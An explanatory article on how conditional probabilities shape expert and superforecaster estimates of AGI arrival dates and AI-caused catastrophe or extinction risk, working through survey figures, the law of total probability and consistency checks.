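# Conditional probabilities in expert forecasts of AI timelines and AI risk

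## What a conditional probability is and where conditions enter AI forecasts

Experts who forecast the arrival and dangers of advanced AI often answer under an assumption that someone else has chosen. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median answer (half the panel answered higher, half lower) was 2% assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, and 10% assuming rapid progress.

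Each figure is a forecast for one scenario, not an overall forecast. In the "slow" scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the "rapid" scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Combining the two figures into a single number would also require the expert's probability for each scenario, which the figures don't include.

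A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another, called the condition, is true. An unconditional probability is a forecaster's overall estimate, taking every possibility into account.

### The arithmetic

Write P(A) for the probability of A, P(A and B) for the probability that both happen, and P(A | B), read "A given B", for the probability of A on the assumption that B is true. One formula links them:

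P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The conditional probability of A given B is the share of futures in which A happens, counting only the futures in which B happens. It is defined only if B has some chance of happening.

Take an invented forecaster who pictures 100 equally likely futures. In 40 of them artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people at most work, arrives by 2070. AI goes on to cause a global catastrophe in 8 of those 40. In the other 60 futures AGI comes later or never, and AI causes a catastrophe in 2. This forecaster holds three different probabilities about catastrophe, all consistent with one another:

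- P(catastrophe | AGI by 2070) = 8/40 = 20%
- P(catastrophe and AGI by 2070) = 8/100 = 8%
- P(catastrophe) = 10/100 = 10%

The order inside the brackets also matters. P(AGI by 2070 | catastrophe) is 80%, because AGI arrives by 2070 in 8 of the 10 futures that end in catastrophe.

The rule that leads from conditional figures back to an overall one is the law of total probability. Divide the future into cases that do not overlap and leave nothing out, such as the possible arrival dates of AGI together with "never". For each case, multiply the risk in that case by the probability of the case. Then add up the results. With C for catastrophe and t for the cases:

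P(C) = Σ P(C | t) × P(t), summed over every t

The invented forecaster has two cases, so the sum is (20% × 40%) + (3.3% × 60%) = 8% + 2% = 10%.

Because the overall risk is a weighted average of the conditional risks, it must lie within their range. A panelist who answers 2% for slow progress, 10% for rapid progress and figures between those for intermediate scenarios must have an overall forecast between 2% and 10%. The overall risk can also change a lot when the conditional risks stay the same. If the invented forecaster raises their probability of AGI by 2070 from 40% to 80% and changes nothing else, the overall risk rises from 10% to about 17%.

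The law applies to one person's probabilities but need not hold for a group's medians, because the person who gives the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the next. Multiplying one panel median by another therefore gives an approximation.

### What the forecasters mean by advanced AI

A condition such as "given AGI by 2070" has a meaning only once AGI is defined, and studies define it differently. Two of the best-known surveys of researchers even use the same term, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), for different things. Müller and Bostrom coined the term to avoid the associations of existing ones and used it in a survey from 2012 and 2013, which they reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about a much more demanding version of HLMI for *Thousands of AI Authors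 on the Future of AI*. Definitions of AGI also vary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a long and exact definition, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organization RAND, uses a short and loose one.

| Term | Source | What the AI must be able to do |
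|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Müller and Bostrom | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person |
| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | In every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor |
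| AGI | Sarma and colleagues | Most economically valuable work, at or above human level |

Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effect on the world. The term originally meant AI that brings about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In one forecasting tournament, the threshold is a year in which world output grows by more than 15%. AI could in principle meet every definition in the table without reaching that threshold, if businesses were slow to adopt it or governments restricted it.

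The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every *task*, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, but when they asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two achievements sound nearly the same, and the team could not explain the gap. Sarma and colleagues report that in planning exercises RAND ran in 2024, the policies participants recommended also varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

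A superforecaster is a person with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The term comes from research on geopolitical forecasting, and superforecasters earned their records mostly on short-term political and economic questions. Nobody knows whether their skill carries over to questions about 2070 or 2100, because those forecasts can't be scored yet.

### Where the condition enters

A condition can enter an AI forecast through the question about dates, the question about risk, or the way a date is reported.

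**An assumption in the timeline question.** Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and then to name the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Grace and colleagues put the same words before their HLMI question. The 2047 date above is therefore conditional on there being no such disruption, such as a nuclear war that shuts down research. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 under this assumption, but sees a 10% chance of a disruption before then and no chance of HLMI by 2047 if it happens. That person's unconditional probability of HLMI by 2047 is 45% (0.9 × 50%).

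The wording doesn't define a disruption, so respondents must decide for themselves whether, for example, a collapse of investment in AI or a legal ban on large AI projects would count. Sarma and colleagues state a broader assumption for most of their analysis, that the current course of investment and improvement persists. They also point out that a long stagnation, like those AI has been through before, remains plausible.

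**Risk questions that assume a level of AI or an arrival date.** The mildest condition is only that the technology will exist at some point. Respondents to both surveys of researchers had to assume this about HLMI, then divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The average probability on the worst outcome was 18% in Müller and Bostrom's survey and 9% in the 2023 one. For respondents who doubt that HLMI will ever exist, the overall probability of a catastrophe from HLMI is lower than the figure they gave.

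A stricter condition also specifies when AGI arrives. In *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...* (2022), Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, asked for the existential risk if AGI arrives in each of several periods. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The forecast was 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for the last four decades of the century.

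The 2% and 10% that opened this section are also forecasts of this kind, but the condition is a scenario instead of a date. A scenario is a written description of how far AI has progressed by a given year. Such forecasts can also cover benefits. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow.

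**Some forecast dates apply only if the event happens at all.** This condition is the easiest to miss because the result looks like an ordinary timeline. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year this would happen if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. For the conditional question, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

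The median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which has a forecast probability of 80%. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives an overall chance of AGI of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. Readers will naturally take "median 2050" to mean even odds of AGI by 2050, and the institute omits the condition in its own heading for the result, which refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

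Some forecasts of harm use the same two-part form. The median expert in the May–June survey put a 62% chance on AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. If such an event happens, the forecast chance that it comes by 2035 was 50%. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of about 31% by 2035.

Researchers can also introduce this condition after collecting answers. Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick "never" instead of naming a year, then reported those answers separately and left them out of the averages. For the 90% mark, 28 of 170 respondents ticked "never", so the median of 2075 and mean of 2183 describe only those who thought the probability would reach 90% at some point. Counting "never" as later than any year would make the median later.

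### Why forecasters use the form

Forecasters can agree on the overall probability of an AI catastrophe but disagree about the probabilities behind it. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk at 10%. One thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving and would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if it did. The other is certain that AGI will arrive and puts the risk from it at 10%. To find their disagreement, they would have to compare their estimates of the probability of AGI and the probability of catastrophe given AGI.

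Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used conditional forecasts "to separate disagreement about AI capabilities from disagreement about economic impacts". Respondents gave "unconditional (all-things-considered)" forecasts of growth, employment and inequality in the United States, then forecasts of the same quantities under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and then their probability for each scenario. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Another economist had argued that experts differ about AI's economic effects mainly because they differ about how fast AI will improve. The survey's finding may not carry over to forecasts of catastrophe.

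Conditional figures also let readers supply their own dates, which is useful because forecast dates keep changing. The year by which HLMI was given a 50% chance of arriving went from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. The median date for AGI on Metaculus, which uses its own, easier criteria, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. An overall risk estimate from 2020 includes that year's timeline forecast, and readers can't separate the two. Risks given by arrival date can be combined with any timeline. With the Metaculus figures, someone sure that AGI will come in the 2030s gets a risk of 28%, and someone who splits their probability equally between the 2030s and the following two decades gets 22%. This works only if whatever changed the reader's mind about dates has no bearing on the danger. News of a sudden technical breakthrough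 might well change both.

A decision can matter in some futures and hardly at all in others. Safety research on today's machine-learning methods, for example, is more likely to apply to the AI that eventually matters if that AI arrives soon, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes. Someone deciding whether to fund this research will find the risk given early arrival more useful than the risk averaged over every date. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to build forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines would shift under different investment or diplomatic choices, because knowing only that an event has a 20% chance does little to help an official judge whether a particular policy would change it. Governments can decide these conditions, whereas the arrival date in most risk questions is a supposition about the world.

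## Surveys of AI researchers: dates that assume science continues

In one early survey, participants did give dates under a condition that governments control. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the answers of 21 people at a March 2009 AGI conference, most of them active AI researchers. They gave dates for four milestones, such as passing the Turing test, which here meant holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a human. They then gave dates again, supposing that AGI research received $100 billion a year.

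The money moved the dates by only a few years, according to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, the research group that later ran the survey of 2,778 researchers. A typo had turned the sum into $1 billion for some participants. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that many participants thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and several expected so much money to slow the work by turning researchers into administrators. Their doubts were probably sincere, since they stood to receive the money.

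In a related question in 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half the funding, half the researcher effort, or half the fall in the price of computing. Respondents thought all three factors had contributed substantially, and the fall in computing prices the most. The two surveys had different respondents and covered different decades, but the contrast suggests that theories of progress popular at one small conference strongly influenced the 2009 answers.

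The 2009 participants also estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company. Only four gave the same figure for all three. The others thought the risk depended on the developer, but disagreed about which was the most dangerous.

### The assumption and its wording

Later surveys mostly used one fixed condition. Sandberg and Bostrom asked 35 conference participants in 2011 for dates "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". A year later, Müller and Bostrom, who wanted answers they could compare with earlier ones, kept the idea but replaced the catastrophe with a "major negative disruption" to science. The new wording is broader because many people would count a long collapse in research funding, which few would call a global catastrophe, as a major disruption to science.

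On that assumption, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that HLMI would exist by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. HLMI here has the easier definition, a machine that can carry out most human professions. The assumption applies only to this question, which begins "For the purposes of this question". The next two questions instead asked respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist", without giving a date or mentioning disruption.

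In the first of the two, respondents estimated how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30 years. The medians were 10% and 75%. Müller and Bostrom's abstract reports an even chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050, followed by superintelligence less than 30 years later. The chance that HLMI arrives by 2040 *and* superintelligence follows within 30 years is about 50% × 75%, or 38%. Cases where HLMI arrives later but superintelligence follows sooner would raise the chance of superintelligence by 2070, but by how much depends on answers that nobody collected. The medians therefore don't show that experts thought superintelligence more likely than not by 2070. All these estimates also assume that science continues undisrupted.

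The second question asked for probabilities on five outcomes for humanity. The averages were 24% for extremely good, 28% for good on balance, 17% for neutral, 13% for bad on balance and 18% for extremely bad. Müller and Bostrom report these figures under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", and in their abstract they present the roughly one-in-three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome as a forecast about the development of superintelligence. But respondents had assumed only that HLMI would exist, so anyone who doubted that superintelligence would follow was also counting futures without it.

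The 18% also depends on who replied. Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 replies. Of these, 72 came from participants in two conferences on AGI, who put 24% on the extremely bad outcome. Members of the Greek association for AI gave it 6%, and the most-cited authors in the field gave it 8%.

AI Impacts reused the no-disruption wording in its own surveys, which Katja Grace has led since 2016. In 2023, the combined forecast gave HLMI, in the stricter sense that covers every task, a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Grace and colleagues got these dates by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and averaging the curves.

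Unlike Müller and Bostrom's survey, "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" kept answers of "never" in the calculation, counting them as 100 million years. The 2047 date therefore assumes that science continues undisrupted, but not that HLMI will eventually arrive.

### The same assumption, two dates

The forecasts also depended on how the survey asked for a date. Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each. They gave the other half three periods, such as the next 20 years, and asked for the probability of HLMI within each. The first half's answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second half's gave a 50% chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, combines the two.

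Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that the effect is present in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. When the survey asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years, but when it asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%.

Both halves of the respondents had read the same assumption about science, so a forecast can double in length even when its condition does not change. The 2023 survey's forecast was still earlier than the previous year's in either format, since even the longer figure of 34 years was below the 37 years that the 2022 survey found with both formats combined.

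### Testing whether the assumption explains the 70-year gap

The largest discrepancy in the AI Impacts surveys is between the forecasts for when AI could do every task (HLMI) and for when every occupation could be automated, which Grace and colleagues call "full automation of labor". Respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, 69 years later. They gave full automation of labor a 10% chance by 2037, ten years later than the same odds for HLMI.

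One possible reason, as Grace and colleagues point out, is that only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues. People who answered about occupations could allow for wars, collapses and bans. That should make their dates later, and the published figures allow a rough test of how much later.

Suppose the two questions describe the same event, and that a disruption would rule it out for good. Write H(t) for the chance of the event by year t if nothing disrupts science, and d for the chance that a disruption comes first. Then:

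overall chance by year t = (1 − d) × H(t)

The overall chance reaches 50% when H(t) reaches 50% / (1 − d). Adamczewski's annotated version of the published HLMI curve shows it passing 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, and a table kept by AI Impacts puts 90% in 2186. Drawing straight lines between those points gives the following dates.

| Chance of a disruption that rules the event out | H(t) needed for an overall 50% | Overall even-odds date | Years of the gap explained |
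|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 2059 | 12 |
| 20% | 63% | 2073 | 26 |
| 30% | 71% | 2092 | 45 |
| 38% | 81% | 2115 | 68 |

The real curve rises steeply and then flattens, so it reaches each level slightly sooner than a straight line. The dates in the table are therefore slightly late, and the assumption explains somewhat less than the last column suggests.

Expected disruption could therefore explain the whole gap only if respondents saw a nearly 40% chance that something would stop science for good before machines could do every job. Other answers in the same survey make this hard to believe. For the half of the sample that was asked about fixed periods, Adamczewski gives average probabilities of 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for full automation within 10 years, and 34.7% and 12.3% within 20 years. If fear of disruption caused the difference, respondents must have put the chance of a permanent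 halt to science by 2033 at about two thirds, but seen almost no further danger in the decade after that.

The same respondents' answers about retail salespeople provide a better check. They were asked about this job before they were asked about full automation, and also without the assumption that science continues. Among the half given fixed periods, the median answer was a 90% chance that machines could do the job within 50 years. A permanent halt to science would have prevented this too, so the median respondent can't have put the chance of a halt coming first above 10%. The median answer for full automation within the same 50 years was 10%.

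According to the table, if the chance of disruption is 10%, the assumption accounts for at most 12 of the 69 years, or about a sixth. This figure is rough because it mixes medians with averages, and because a disruption could come after machines can do retail sales but before they can do the last occupation. But the assumption is probably a minor cause of the gap. The gap also changed from 77 years in 2016 to 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, while the wording stayed the same.

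There are several other possible explanations. Before people gave a date for full automation, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and give a date for it. They often named jobs in computing and mathematics, the sciences and health care. Someone who has just considered the hardest case will probably give a later date for all occupations together than someone who reads the phrase "every task" without having done so.

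Respondents may also have misread the question. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but Sarma and colleagues describe full automation in their review as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If professional analysts read the question this way, some respondents, who spent a median of about 16 minutes on the whole survey, may have too. An occupation brings to mind employers, licenses and customers more than a task does.

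Adamczewski regards tasks and occupations as two framings of one question and combines the answers, giving each equal weight. With median answers instead of averages, this yields a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A combined figure has the clear advantage of reflecting both sets of answers, whereas six of the seven papers Adamczewski found that cite the survey and report either date gave only the earlier one, for HLMI. But only half of the weight comes from answers that assume undisrupted science, so it's unclear what the combined date is conditional on. Adamczewski's recommended summary sentence mentions the assumption only in a footnote. If the assumption accounts for only about a sixth of the gap between the two dates, this ambiguity matters little.

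### Four questions about extinction

The 2023 survey had four questions that covered outcomes as bad as human extinction. Everyone received the one about the long-run impact of HLMI, which comes almost unchanged from Müller and Bostrom. Each person also received one of the other three, chosen at random, on the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first was about "future AI advances" causing this outcome, the second was about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it, and the third added a 100-year limit to the first. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the exact wording of these three.

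| Question | Assumes HLMI? | Time limit | Cause | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of HLMI | Yes, "at some point" | None | HLMI | 5% | 38% |
| General | No | None | AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | No | None | Inability to control AI | 10% | 51% |
| Next 100 years | No | 100 years | AI advances | 5% | 41% |

This is where the often-quoted range of 38% to 51% comes from. It is the share of researchers who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, not a range of estimates of the risk itself.

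The meaning of the questions explains only part of the range. The question about extinction within 100 years should get lower answers than the general one, which has no time limit, and it does, at 41% against 47%. Answers to the loss-of-control question should also be no higher than answers to the general one, because AI could cause extinction in other ways, such as if someone used an obedient AI to build a weapon. But they were higher.

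Chance may partly explain the difference. Different people answered the two questions, about 1,300 in one group and 660 in the other, and with groups of this size a difference of four percentage points can easily arise by luck. But the medians also differed in the same direction in the 2022 survey, at 5% and 10%. Respondents may have read a condition into the question about control. It asks for the chance that people fail to control AI *and* that this leads to extinction, but a hurried reader could take it to mean "if we can't control it, how likely is extinction?", and that probability may be far higher. Naming a specific cause may also make the outcome easier to imagine.

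The HLMI question is also puzzling, because its condition should push the answers up. If only HLMI could drive humanity to extinction, the chance of extinction given HLMI can't be lower than the chance overall. Yet this question had the smallest share of answers at 10% or more. Its other features probably explain this. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which reminds them that things could go well. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", with no mention of disempowerment. And "future AI advances" may cause harm before any machine can perform every task. The gap between 38% and 47% therefore doesn't measure how assuming HLMI affects a risk estimate, because the two questions differ in too many other ways.

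AI Impacts draws a more modest conclusion from the set. If the median researcher gives a 5% chance of extinction or something similar within 100 years, that researcher should give at least 5% to it ever happening, so the median estimate of the general risk is at least 5%. This reasoning works for the three questions that don't assume HLMI, but not for the one that does. Someone who gives a 5% chance of such an outcome given HLMI, and an 80% chance that HLMI will ever exist, gives only 4% overall unless they also see a danger from lesser AI.

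On the HLMI question, the average probability for the worst outcome fell from 18% in Müller and Bostrom's survey to 9% a decade later in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, while the two good outcomes stayed almost the same, at 23% and 29%. Most of the apparent change could come from the later survey having no group from the AGI conferences, rather than from researchers growing calmer. The two technical groups in the earlier survey had already given averages close to 9%. The definition of HLMI had also changed.

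All these answers date from October 2023. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and described the new results as "coming soon" around October 2025, when the 2023 results appeared in a journal. The 2024 results don't appear to have come out since. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

### The 2026 expert panel's date for AGI

The newest forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. Its median date is 2050, assuming that most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thought that condition was 80% likely to be met.

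LEAP's 2050 date does not simply confirm the 2047 date from the AI Impacts survey, because the two rest on different conditions. The 2047 date assumes that nothing disrupts science. LEAP's experts did not assume this, so the 20% chance that the panel does not reach agreement this century includes the possibility of a war or a ban, along with technical failure and an arrival after 2100. The 2050 date is conditional on the panel reaching agreement this century.

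When the 20% is included, the overall chance is only 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50% / 80%). That is halfway between the conditional figures for those two years, 50% and 75%, so linear interpolation puts the date at about 2057.

The correction is modest because 80% is high. If the experts had given a 60% chance of agreement before 2100 and the same conditional years, the overall chance would be 45% in 2065, and the even-odds date would be later than that. If they had given less than 50%, there would be no even-odds date this century, although the headline date could still be 2050. The superforecasters on the panel also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40%.

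The question is also about whether most panelists agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as whether it exists. AGI could exist for years before most of them accept that it meets the definition, or they could accept it too soon. LEAP is a three-year project, so no panel vote is planned for most of the century the question covers. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after a reader showed that it had mishandled a question of this kind, in which panelists predict what the panel will say.

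The multiplication itself is only approximate, because the 80% and the 50% are medians from two separate questions. Here are three invented experts whose medians match the panel's:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Expert C | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own overall forecasts is 25%. If A and B swapped their answers in the middle column, both medians would stay the same, but the overall forecasts would become 15%, 40% and 86%, with a median of 40%.

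After the swap, the experts rank in the same order on both questions, so the one most confident that AGI will come this century also expects it soonest. When a panel has an odd number of members and they all rank this way, the product of the medians is exactly right. The pattern probably holds loosely for LEAP, since someone who thinks AGI is close has little reason to doubt that it will arrive by 2100. If so, 40% by 2050 is a fair estimate. To get the exact figure, the institute would have to multiply each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

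## A forecasting tournament: extinction risk with and without AGI by 2070

In connection with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people for the risk of extinction both with and without an assumed arrival date for AGI, which none of the surveys did. From June to October 2022, 169 people answered 59 questions about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other sources. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which treats the results as "the gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophes.

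About half of the participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts, some on AI and others on different threats. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But Hadshar's table of AI forecasts includes 88 superforecasters, so the two totals are probably swapped.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the tournament's four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the institute merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants also wrote more than 5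 million words explaining their forecasts, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations.

The institute used "reciprocal scoring" to reward forecasts for dates after 2030 without waiting for the outcome. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and whoever predicted the others' forecasts most accurately scored highest. People who are good at predicting other forecasters may not be good at predicting the future. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters.

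*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

The teams argued mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and whether it would have a plausible way to kill nearly everyone. Forecasters who assume that the AI arrives have only the second question left to answer. The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, and one team pointed out that uncontacted tribes alone may number about ten thousand people. Other participants replied that AI could design pathogens, help to start a nuclear war or invent weapons nobody has thought of, and that it would need to succeed only once.

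### The conditional questions

The institute asked conditional questions about AI extinction only after the tournament, in a survey that ran from November 2022 to February 2023. The respondents were 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts from the tournament. They received no reward for accuracy and did not discuss the questions in teams. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, while the survey was running.

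The survey defined AGI as a situation in which "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or in which AI transforms the world just as profoundly. Transformative AI meant a year in which world output grows by more than 15%. The first row of the table shows the tournament answers of only the people who took the survey, so its figures are lower than those for all participants.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
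|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

Hadshar concludes that superforecasters "more than quadruple" their forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 when they assume AGI or transformative AI by 2070. The AI experts' forecast triples when they assume AGI and rises by half when they assume transformative AI.

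Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters' figures for 2200 are more than ten times their unconditional figure for 2100. But the 2200 figures cover an extra century in which extinction could happen, and they also include the assumption about AI. Without an unconditional forecast for 2200, there is no way to tell how much of the increase comes from each.

### How much of the fourfold rise survives

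The two questions were about different events. Tournament forecasters estimated how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The later survey asked people to assume AGI by 2070 and then answer, "What is the probability of human extinction by" 2100, and by 2200. It named no cause and, according to Hadshar, gave no further details on extinction. The missing cause could matter a great deal, though Hadshar describes the definitions as "slightly different". Someone who took the survey question literally would have included extinction from nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids.

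The tournament also asked about extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave that a 1% chance. Read literally, then, the survey shows superforecasters giving human extinction the same 1% chance with or without AGI by 2070. The experts' figures also match, since experts of all kinds gave 6% for extinction from any cause and the AI experts gave 6% given AGI. These comparisons involve overlapping rather than identical groups, but the questions are closer in wording than those behind the "more than quadruple" comparison.

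How much AGI raises the superforecasters' estimate of *AI-caused* extinction depends on how they read the question, and on how much risk they saw from everything else. Their separate forecasts for nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to only 0.09%. Subtracting their AI forecast from their any-cause forecast leaves much more, 0.62%. (Medians needn't add up, and the institute asked about the total separately.)

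| How superforecasters read the question | AI extinction risk given AGI by 2070 | Multiple of 0.225% |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 1% | 4.4 |
| Any cause, with other risks at 0.09% | 0.91% | 4.0 |
| Any cause, with other risks at 0.62% | 0.38% | 1.7 |

The published medians therefore support a rise of between 1.7 and 4.4 times. The upper part of that range seems more likely, because people who have just read "assume AGI" will probably think of AI when they are next asked about extinction. The AI experts also gave a lower figure for transformative AI (3%) than experts in general gave for extinction from any cause (6%), which would be odd if the AI experts had counted every danger. But nobody can settle this without asking the respondents, and "more than quadruple" is the strongest claim their answers can support.

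The unconditional estimate also averages in futures without AGI, which are presumably safer. A higher estimate conditional on AGI is therefore unsurprising, and only the size of the increase is informative.

The setting could also have affected the answers, since people gave the first figure after months of debate in the tournament and the second in an unrewarded survey. Both asked whether economic growth would exceed 15% in any year by 2100. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey, so the setting seems to have made little difference to them. The AI experts' median fell from 25% to 5%, but only five of them had answered in the tournament.

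Rounding is a cruder problem. Superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at exactly 1% both given AGI and given transformative AI, although they thought AGI was more than three times as likely. In a quick survey, respondents may use 1% to mean "very unlikely". The public's answers to extinction questions also change enormously with the wording.

### Whether the answers fit the groups' own timelines

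The unconditional and conditional figures together limit how likely AGI by 2070 can be. Write C for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and A for AGI by 2070, and suppose for now that respondents read both questions as being about AI. The law of total probability gives:

P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A)

If AI could cause extinction by 2100 only when AGI arrived by 2070, the second part would be zero and P(A) would equal P(C) / P(C | A). That is 0.225% / 1%, or 22.5%, for superforecasters and 2% / 6%, or 33%, for AI experts. If AI could also cause extinction without AGI by 2070, the second part would be above zero and P(A) would be lower. So 22.5% and 33% are the highest chances of AGI by 2070 that fit each group's two risk estimates.

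The same survey asked for that chance directly. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the medians were 13% for superforecasters and 20% for AI experts. Both are below the maximum, so the answers are all consistent, and they imply an extinction risk for futures without AGI by 2070.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of AGI by 2070 that fits | 22.5% | 33% |
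| Own forecast of AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Chance of AGI by 2070 followed by extinction | 0.13% | 1.2% |
| Chance of AI extinction without AGI by 2070 | 0.095% | 0.8% |
| AI extinction risk given no AGI by 2070 | 0.11% | 1% |

About 40% of each group's total AI risk comes from futures without AGI by 2070. This is plausible, since AGI could arrive in the 2070s or 2080s, and some teams also worried about simpler AI in control of weapons or power grids. The last row also gives a better measure of the effect of assuming AGI by 2070. For superforecasters, extinction from AI is about nine times as likely with AGI by 2070 as without it (1% against 0.11%). The fourfold figure is smaller because it compares the risk in futures with AGI by 2070 to the overall risk, which already includes those futures.

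The answers are much less consistent with the tournament's own timelines. One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 21% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Linear interpolation gives about 42% by 2070, nearly twice the maximum. The AI experts gave 46% already by 2050. However, Bostrom might count something less than a full substitute for human labor as AGI, and only five AI experts answered.

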